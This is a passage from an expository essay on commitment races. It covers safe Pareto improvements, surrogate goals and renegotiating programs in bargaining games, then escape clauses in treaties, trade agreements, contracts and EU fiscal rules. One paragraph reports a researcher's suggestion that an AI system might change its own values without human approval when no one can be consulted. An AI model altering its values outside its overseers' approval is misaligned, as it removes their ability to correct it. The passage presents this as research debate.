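The other kind of clause leaves the demands alone and changes what happens if they are incompatible. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever the original bargaining would have produced. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who send representatives to play for them. The players trust their representatives' skill but can't predict how they will play, so the players agree to restrict the strategies the representatives may consider and to change how they value the outcomes, in a way that benefits everyone however the representatives play.

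For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and country 1 has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to country 1 and 0.3 to country 2, while the lottery is worth 0.6 and 0.4. The countries have to agree on how likely each was to win, or on a simulation to decide the winner, but they don't have to agree on who deserves the territory. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

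"Safe" here means that nobody loses if the original bargaining stays the same. An agent that expects a milder clash may bargain differently.

Suppose players 1 and 2 agree that if their demands for 6.67 and 5 clash, they will take 4 and 3 instead of fighting and getting nothing. Player 1 can have 5 for certain by accepting player 2's terms. If it demands 6.67, player 2 yields with probability p. Without the clause, the high demand is worth 6.67p, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. With the clause, it is worth 6.67p + 4(1 − p), which is more than 5 if p is above 0.375.

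If p is one half, player 1 would have settled for 5 without the clause, and player 2 would also have got 5. With the clause, player 1 demands 6.67 and gets 5.33 on average. Player 2 gets 3.33 when it yields and 3 when it doesn't, for an average of 3.17. The clause therefore lowers player 2's average payoff by almost 2 and the average total from 10 to 8.5, even though it seemed to help both players.

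Player 2 also has more reason to hold out. Suppose it believes player 1 will back down with probability r if it resists. Without the clause, resisting is better than accepting 3.33 only if r is above two-thirds. With the clause, r need only be above one-sixth. Player 2 will therefore yield less often, which may lower p enough for player 1 to give up the high demand. But if each player overestimates the chance that the other will back down, they will clash more often than before.

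### Keeping the incentives the same

Changing only the result of a clash alters the balance between insisting and conceding. One solution is to improve the other outcomes in proportion. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Player 2 has an extra option, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose this because swerving is always better for it. But the total payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so the players can use this option to make both better off.

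They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, reveal the slips together, and then carry out the actions and payments they have attached to that pair of slips.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither dares | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

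For example, if only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and receives 3 of the 8 from player 1. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so a player who thinks the other will dare with probability q should dare if q is below one-sixth, with or without the agreement. The crash is much less harmful, but the payoff for swerving against a driver who dares has also risen, from 1 to 3, so daring is no more tempting than before.

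Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. This is reasonable for agents that maximise their expected payoff. It would be less reasonable for people, who might take a crash less seriously if it were worth −2, even if all the other payoffs had changed in proportion.

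The method doesn't work directly for players 1 and 2. If player 1's payoff from a clash is raised to 4, its threshold stays at 0.75 only if the agreement that now gives it 5 gives it 6 instead. Player 2 gets 5 from that agreement and mustn't lose anything, so the two would need 11 in total, but only 10 is available. In general, the players can't rescale the payoffs by themselves if the original bargaining has two different outcomes in which neither side can gain without the other losing.

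They could do so with money from outside. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the players' choices. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree that if their demands clash, they will collect the 10 peacefully and hand all of it to the outsider. An outsider who puts the chance of a clash at 30 per cent would pay up to 3 for this contract in advance. If the players share that sum equally, each is 1.5 better off whatever happens, and player 1's threshold is still 0.75. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements exist in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. But the outsider has to worry that the players, once paid, will secretly arrange never to clash.

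A surrogate goal is another way to soften a clash without encouraging threats. An agent comes to care about avoiding something harmless, such as being squirted with a water pistol, and gives in to threats of it as often as it would have to threats against its life. An opponent who finds the water pistol slightly easier to use will threaten with that instead. If the agent refuses and the opponent carries out the threat, nobody dies. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later.

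An agent with a surrogate goal has to give in to the harmless threat as often as it would have given in to the original one. If it gives in less often, its opponent will go back to the original threat, and if it gives in more often, it will attract more threats. One advantage of a surrogate goal is that an agent can adopt it on its own, although the opponent still has to notice and believe the change.

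### Programs that renegotiate

In a program game, each player's program can read the other's, so players can build the clause into their programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that each contain a default, such as "demand 6.67". Each program first checks whether the other is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it follows its default. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults, and if the result would be wasteful, it proposes an improvement. The players carry out the improvement if their proposals match, and otherwise follow their defaults.

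If both players use renegotiating programs with their original defaults, neither can end up worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that each player will consider using a renegotiating program at least as good as using its default, provided the player is certain that no one will punish it for doing so. Not being punished means that a counterpart who doesn't end up renegotiating with the program will treat it exactly as they would have treated its default.

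But the proposals may not match. If player 1 proposes (4, 3) and player 2 proposes (3, 4), they fight and get nothing, although either proposal would have been better for both. This is the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. Each program can solve it by naming a set of results it would accept. If player 1 accepts anything that gives player 2 at most 3, and player 2 accepts anything that gives player 1 at most 3, the sets overlap, and the best result in the overlap is (3, 3).

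A program's set also has to depend on the other program's set. Suppose player 1 adds (3, 4) to its set in case it meets a player 2 who will accept nothing else. If it instead meets a player 2 who would also accept (4, 3), the rule for choosing within the overlap may pick (3, 4), leaving player 1 with 3 when it could have had 4. So player 1 should add (3, 4) only when it can tell that the other program would refuse (4, 3).

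With sets of this kind, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players can guarantee each of them at least

the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome.

In Chicken, the efficient outcomes give a driver 1, 0 or −1, and the worst of these, −1, is the payoff from giving way completely. The drivers can therefore replace a certain crash, worth −10 to each, with something worth at least −1 to each, such as a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

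The proof assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can read each other's programs exactly. They must be able to fine-tune the outcome, for example by lottery. If they add results to the overlap that everyone likes at least as much as the previous choice, their rule for choosing within it must never leave anyone worse off. Each player must be certain that others won't respond to its more generous set by withdrawing options it wanted, and must prefer that set when a less generous one gives it the same expected payoff. The players' beliefs about each other's programs may otherwise be badly wrong, so the guarantee doesn't require them to have solved equilibrium selection.

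The players can't count on much more than this minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues constructed cases in which the players renegotiate repeatedly, improving the result each time, and still finish barely above the minimum. Each player keeps its concessions small because it expects the other to concede almost everything by the end.

The guarantee favors player 1 over player 2. Because player 2 can never get more than 5, every efficient agreement gives player 1 at least 5, while player 2 may get anything from 0 to 5. The guaranteed payoffs are therefore (5, 0). Player 2 is no better off than if they had fought, but player 1 gets as much from a clash as it would from accepting player 2's demand. Player 1 so loses nothing by demanding 6.67, and should do so if there is any chance that player 2 will yield.

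DiGiovanni acknowledges a related flaw in the published method. A program offers its fallback to any counterpart that renegotiates in the right format, however aggressively, so the counterpart has little to lose by being aggressive. He thinks the program should offer the fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder against agents willing to renegotiate. Counterparts that bargained harder would then lose the fallback that made doing so attractive. This fix seems straightforward to him, but he wants to confirm formally that it works.

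He distinguishes two standards for deciding whether an agent has bargained harder. Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had not joined the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not join.

Player 1 can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose it expects player 2 to accept the (4, 3) clause and puts p at one half. It commits to demanding 6.67 whether or not player 2 has the clause, but it would have demanded 5 if it had known that player 2 would not have it. Player 2 would want to rule this out, but checking it is as hard as it was for Alice to find out why a driver had committed.

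Under the assumptions of the 2024 proof, the first standard is enough for each player to prefer renegotiation to its original program. DiGiovanni says it is less clear exactly why an agent should insist on the second, though some researchers consider it important. One reason to insist on it is that player 1 might raise its demand because it expects any clash to be mild, then meet someone without the clause and end up in a real fight that it would otherwise have avoided.

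Programs that others can read also have a drawback that no clause removes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

### Whether capable agents would find this easy

These clauses would matter much less if advanced agents could avoid commitment races without help. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that they could, by taking their time and not looking at anyone else's commitment until they had made their own. According to the post, the only other deadline is that an agent must commit before its reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate.

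If Alice will not look at the other driver until she has finished thinking, he gains nothing by committing before she does. That would remove the pressure that made her commit with no exceptions, and she could spend all ten hours working out her ten exceptions.

But the argument was about superintelligent systems in distant parts of the universe that know one another only through simulation. Drivers on the same road may learn of each other's commitments whether they want to or not. Even a distant agent might imagine its counterpart accurately by accident. For this reason, the post at one stage gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later, a correction described the further flaw involving agents that commit before they understand why doing so benefits them.

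More time doesn't ensure that demands will be compatible either. Players 1 and 2 could each study bargaining for a century without looking at the other and still prefer different solutions. The post relied on superintelligent agents guessing each other's demands quite well. They may, but that depends on how they would choose among reasonable standards, and having plenty of time doesn't guarantee accurate guesses.

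After the correction, the post still made the more modest claim that graded penalties can stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster. These penalties are themselves a clause for clashing commitments, leaving each player with 47 per cent of a pie when both claim 51 per cent.

More generally, if both claim c per cent, where c is at least 50, each gets 200 − 3c per cent. Claims of 55 per cent leave each with 35, claims of 60 leave each with 20, and if both claim two-thirds, neither gets anything. So the assertion holds for small overlaps, but the loss grows quickly.

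For players 1 and 2, the same rule gives 3.33 and 1.67. This is much better than fighting, but half of the 10 is still lost. The rule also lowers the threshold at which player 1 should demand 6.67, from 0.75 to 0.5. Its penalties are harsher than those of the (4, 3) clause, so it encourages high demands less than that clause does, but still more than the prospect of a fight would.

### Adopting a clause in time

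A renegotiation clause works only if both players adopt it before their commitments become irrevocable. If player 1 has already bound itself to fight anyone who refuses to give it 6.67, a clause in player 2's program has no effect. If each player independently has an 80 per cent chance of adopting the clause in time, it will apply in only 64 per cent of clashes.

Adopting such a clause is still easier than choosing exceptions, because a player doesn't have to know what the dispute will be about or wait for the other to adopt the clause first. If nobody punishes it for being willing to renegotiate, it loses nothing by adopting the clause alone. But the players may race over the fallback. If player 1 binds itself first to accept only (4, 3), player 2 does best to agree, though it would have preferred (3, 4). They would be racing over a difference of 1 each, instead of over whether they get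 anything at all.

The outcome is less clear when one player commits first and the other responds. The 2024 proof assumes that the players commit independently. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but he says this needs a more careful check. A player that commits first might try to influence the other's commitment by announcing its own, and its willingness to renegotiate might reveal something about how much it fears a fight.

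An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal even earlier, before it makes any other commitment about bargaining. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will set its demands knowing that threats against that goal will hurt it. If it sets its demands first, expecting a surrogate goal to absorb the threats later, it has less reason to be moderate.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center published DiGiovanni's agenda in April, after outside participants at a February workshop stressed the need to clarify the concepts and to test AI models for unambiguously bad behaviour. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that earlier systems, or the people in charge of them, will rule this out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human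 approval, which seems sensible. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

The agenda includes plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and to help AI companies avoid closing off the option. Based on anecdotal evidence, DiGiovanni thinks current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of explanation. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that attempts to keep the option open could backfire by delaying commitments that would have supported it.

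## Escape clauses in treaties, public policy and contracts

Governments and companies often bind themselves for decades without knowing which exceptions they will need. Treaties are useful for studying how they handle this problem, because there are thousands of them and many include explicit provisions for it.

Some treaties let members leave. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites a random sample of 142 treaties, 60 per cent of which had a clause allowing this. The usual clause requires six or twelve months' notice but no explanation. Such a loose commitment would be useless to Alice in Chicken, but it works better for states, because a state that leaves gives up the cooperation it joined for. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and more than 96 per cent of those treaties had never lost a member.

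An escape clause lets a party suspend some of its obligations for a time without leaving the agreement or breaking it. If using the clause required no justification or sacrifice, parties would use it whenever it suited them. Drafters therefore usually either have someone judge whether the circumstances justify using it or require the party that uses it to give something up in return.

### Leaving the judgment until later

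Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, even if the treaty has no escape clause. The state may do so only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change has radically transformed the obligations they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking its own obligations.

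This is the kind of exception Alice found so hard to write, one for events that nobody had imagined. States cannot use it if they created their own excuse, much as Alice wanted to exclude drivers who had jammed their steering on purpose. But the words "fundamental", "essential" and "radically" give little guidance until somebody applies them to a case.

In its *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether changed circumstances allowed Hungary to end a treaty. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks on the Danube, with an upper dam at Gabčíkovo and a lower one at Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing environmental damage, and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. It argued that politics, the project's economics, environmental knowledge and environmental law had all changed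 fundamentally since 1977.

The Court rejected this. It found that the political changes were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose. The project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty let the parties agree to take account of new environmental standards. Hungary had also pleaded a "state of necessity", a separate defence for a state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent danger. The Court found that the danger was too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways to deal with it, and that Hungary had helped cause the situation. Czechoslovakia had meanwhile diverted the river on its own territory, which the Court also found unlawful. The judgment, cited as *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, left the treaty in force until both sides agreed to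 end it.

A state can't escape a treaty merely because the bargain has turned out badly. A note from the Energy Charter, *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, describes the Article 62 exception as well established in customary law but usable only in exceptional circumstances. This strictness protects states that rely on treaties, but it also means that Article 62 offers little help to a state that has bound itself unwisely.

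The Danube case was also slow. The International Court of Justice gave its judgment eight years after Hungary suspended work, and it could hear the case only because both sides had signed a special agreement in 1993 to bring it there. The court told them to negotiate, and years later they still had not carried out the judgment. But the process gave them a judge they both accepted and time to hear from it before anything irreversible happened, which two drivers in Chicken do not have.

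Exceptions with more specific wording can be just as hard to use. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade for purposes such as protecting health. Rangel's *WTO General Exceptions*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, counts 48 attempts by governments to defend a measure under these exceptions, two of which succeeded. Public Citizen criticizes the WTO, and the count omits unchallenged measures, which may include the most clearly justified ones. Still, a government that signed expecting the exceptions to cover it took a considerable risk.

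Human rights treaties show how escape clauses work when the body that judges their use is weak. Several let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency if they notify the other members and accept review. Lawyers have long feared that governments would use this as an excuse for repression. Helfer describes a study of emergencies from 1976 to 2007 which found that stable democracies, where courts and voters could hold the government to account, were the most likely to use these clauses. They generally said how long the suspension would last and which rights it covered. Less accountable governments that suspended rights generally gave no such details and kept the suspension in force for years. A second study found that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies, including rights that the treaties never allow anyone to suspend, but found no such increase in democracies.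 The treaty wording was much the same for all these governments, but they differed in whether anyone could punish them for a false claim.

### Putting a price on the exception

Charging a government for using an escape clause can partly replace having a judge decide whether the use is justified. Suppose two countries have agreed to keep tariffs low. In 80 per cent of years, a government would gain 1 unit of political support by raising them. In 18 per cent it would gain 5 because an industry is in trouble, and in 2 per cent it would gain 12 because the trouble is severe. The other country loses 3 units whenever the government raises tariffs. Only the government knows how much it would gain. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) also examines this difficulty for trade agreements.

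If escape is free, the government raises tariffs every year. It gains 1.94 on average and the other country loses 3, so together they are 1.06 worse off than if neither country ever escaped. If it has to pay the other country 3 each time, it will escape only in the years when it gains 5 or 12. The other country then loses nothing, and the government is 0.54 better off on average. The government can escape whenever it is willing to pay, without having to prove that its industry is in trouble or to have foreseen what the trouble would be.

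The price of using an escape clause can also be too high. Suppose escape costs 10, and a government that breaks the agreement loses future cooperation worth 8. In a year of severe trouble, paying for the exception leaves the government with 2, while breaking the agreement leaves it with 4, so it breaks the agreement. If each of the two countries independently has a 2 per cent chance of such a year, the agreement is more likely than not to collapse within 18 years. At a price of 3, either government would pay for the exception and stay in the agreement.

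Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, formalised this argument by modelling trade as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which political pressure varies unpredictably between periods. Without an escape clause, cooperation is secure only if the strongest temptation to cheat is smaller than the value of future cooperation. In the example above it is larger, at 12 against 8. With a clause, the price of using it only has to stay below the level at which a government would be just as willing to cheat and leave as to pay and stay. They proved that some agreement with an escape clause is at least as good for both countries as an agreement without one.

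In their model, the payment is a cost to the government that escapes and nobody receives it, which affects how high it should be. If the 3 in the example were wasted, the countries would do slightly worse than if they never escaped (0.54 less 0.6, or −0.06). A payment just above 1 would still deter escape in ordinary years and would leave them about 0.34 ahead.

A government that uses an escape clause pays voluntarily and in public because it wants the other governments to keep cooperating with it. The institution only has to report whether the government has paid. The others tolerate the escape partly because they may want to use the clause themselves one day. All of this depends on repeated dealings, so a driver who will never meet Alice again has no such reason to pay her.

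In a model published in 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann applied an escape clause with a penalty to monetary policy. A government can make a promise of low inflation believable by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but that banker will do too little for the economy after a bad shock. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. If the penalty is 4 and the banker's policy would do 3 units of harm after an ordinary shock, the government tolerates the policy. If the policy would do 9 units of harm after an extreme shock, the banker expects to be dismissed and relaxes it until the harm falls to 4. The government gets its exception without incurring the penalty, and nobody has to describe the extreme shocks beforehand.

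Schelling's house buyer, who bet $5,000 that he would not pay more than $16,000, had in effect also put a price on an exception. If he found out that the house was worth $30,000 to him and not $20,000, he could pay anything less than $25,000, forfeit the $5,000 and still come out ahead, even if he had not foreseen the reason when he made the bet. But a seller who heard about his discovery could hold out for nearly $25,000.

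A single agent can therefore put a price on its own exceptions, if it can find someone to hold the money. The price deters the agent from making exceptions for convenience, but the agent will still pay it both when the need is real and when an opponent has created the need. If Alice had to forfeit a further 3 for swerving, she would still swerve for a committed driver, since losing 4 is better than losing 10, so drivers would still have a reason to commit.

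### How the price affected use

Before the WTO replaced it, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had an escape clause that let a country protect an industry seriously injured by imports. A country that used it had to compensate the exporting countries or face equivalent retaliation. Governments could also use antidumping duties, which they may impose on imports sold at less than a fair value. These duties require no compensation, because the exporter is presumed to have acted unfairly.

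Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used the escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and antidumping measures more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. In the United States, filings under the domestic escape clause never averaged more than 11 a year, while antidumping cases and similar complaints about subsidies reached 92 a year in the early 1980s.

These figures fit the theory that countries use an exception more when they lose less by using it, but serious injury was also the hardest condition to prove. The negotiators who set up the WTO did seem to think that such losses mattered. They wanted countries to use the official clause instead of its substitutes, so they took away the exporters' right to retaliate for the first three years. They also banned "voluntary" export restraints, under which an importing country pressed its partners to limit their own sales.

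Exceptions in currency agreements have been both too loose and too tight. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency if there was a "fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase whose meaning even economists could not agree on. Rosendorff and Milner think this vagueness led countries to use the exception often and limited what the system achieved. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily less tolerant of devaluations as its members moved towards a single currency, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

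Helfer, however, cites research by Krzysztof Pelc which suggests that the trade system did not depend on compensation and retaliation to hold it together. Over the decades, governments used the GATT escape clause more often, while both dwindled to a trivial role. Instead, a government had to show that its circumstances met the stated conditions, and others could challenge it, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. This shift towards reviewing whether exceptions are justified is possible only where the parties have a tribunal.

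### Whether exceptions lead to deeper commitments

Escape clauses might be worth their drawbacks if they make governments willing to promise more. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2009* compares such clauses to a safety valve and to insurance, and suggests that they may help countries open up to trade. This is hard to test because countries that have exceptions available may differ in other ways from countries that don't.

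*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) compared countries that had a domestic antidumping system, which a country needs in order to use antidumping measures, with countries that did not. A country may set up such a system because it is about to join the WTO, and the study found that joining did make this more likely, so it modelled the two decisions together. After this correction, countries with an antidumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter legal limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

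The last result is the most informative because these countries also had lower ordinary tariffs, which suggests that they did not accept strict limits simply because they intended to evade them. The finding relies on a statistical correction, so it is reliable only if the model behind it is. It also applies more to treaties than to commitment races, because exceptions help governments overcome their frequent reluctance to bind themselves, while agents in a commitment race are already too eager to do so.

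The political scientist James Fearon had argued that the longer an agreement will last, the harder the parties will fight over its initial terms, because they will have to live with them. Rosendorff and Milner add that if the parties can escape from time to time, a poor initial share matters less, so they have less reason to hold out for a better one. By the same reasoning, an agent would gain less from winning the race to commit first if the loser could later accept a penalty in return for temporary relief. Rosendorff and Milner's result comes from a model of two identical countries, though. They note that a government easily swayed by its industries would want a light penalty for using the exception and a steadier one would want a heavy penalty, so the two would have to bargain over how heavy it should be.

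### Rigid and flexible contracts

More flexibility can also make an agreement work worse. Oliver Hart and John Moore theorized in 2008 that people treat a contract as a reference point for what they are entitled to. In their theory, someone who gets less feels aggrieved and retaliates by "shading", or doing the job less well without breaking the contract. A contract that leaves the price open gives people more room to disagree about what they deserve.

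*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) reports an experiment that compared rigid contracts with flexible ones. On standard assumptions, the flexible contracts should have been better, since the rigid ones ruled out some worthwhile trades. But flexible contracts led to a significant amount of shading, and rigid ones to much less. The 2008 version of the paper reported that participants often chose rigid contracts even though they sometimes could not trade as a result.

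A made-up example shows how a fixed price can make sense. A buyer values a service at 100. Providing it costs the seller 40 in four cases out of five and 90 in the fifth. With a fixed price of 60, the seller refuses to trade when the cost is 90, so they lose a possible gain of 10 one time in five, or 2 on average. A flexible price saves that trade. But suppose that when the cost is 40, a flexible price sometimes leaves the seller feeling cheated, and he shades the quality of his work, making the service worth 30 less. If this happens in more than one in twelve of those cases, the average loss is more than 2 and the fixed price is better.

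Later experiments narrowed the finding. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that the basic effect persisted when people could make informal agreements and renegotiate. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, they found that it did not hold when the parties had not set the original terms in a competitive market. People seem to accept fixed terms as fair partly because competition produced them. Players 1 and 2, who disagree about how to divide 10, have no market to refer to, so neither may accept a fixed demand from the other as fair. An agent that maximises its own payoff does not shade out of resentment, so the finding matters to it mainly when it is dealing with people.

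### The European Union's fiscal rules

The European Union has recently tested a broadly worded exception on a large scale. Under rules that took effect in 2024, each member state has a path that limits the growth of its government spending over several years. A national escape clause lets a government ask to depart from its path when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its public finances, provided that the departure does not endanger fiscal sustainability in the medium term. The European Commission has to recommend the exception, and the Council, which represents the member governments, has to approve it for a limited time.

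In March 2025 the Commission invited all member states to apply for the clause together so that they could spend up to an extra 1.5 per cent of national output a year on defence for four years. In July the Council approved it for 15 countries, among them Poland, Greece, Finland and Hungary, and in October it added Germany. France, Italy and Spain were not among the sixteen. A country that borrowed the full amount every year would add about 6 per cent of a year's output to its debt, before counting interest and growth.

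The wording only partly fits this use. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was outside these governments' control, but they chose how much to spend in response, and few of them expected military spending to fall back after four years. Critics argued that a temporary exception was the wrong tool for a lasting change in policy. They said that if governments can call their most urgent priority an exceptional circumstance, the next priority will qualify too, and the spending paths will no longer limit spending much.

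The case for using the clause resembles Rosendorff and Milner's argument about escape clauses that are too hard to use. The governments were probably going to rearm anyway, and if the rules had left no room for it, several might have broken them openly. The clause at least limited the amount and duration of the extra spending. Whether it damaged the rules will depend mostly on what happens when the four years end and whether governments ask for more.

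Governments face no penalty for using the clause, so its effect depends on how strictly the Commission and the Council judge each request. The Commission had itself asked governments to submit requests, and by October 2025 sixteen of the 27 governments in the Council had done so. In the Danube case, by contrast, neither party had a vote on the Court's decision.
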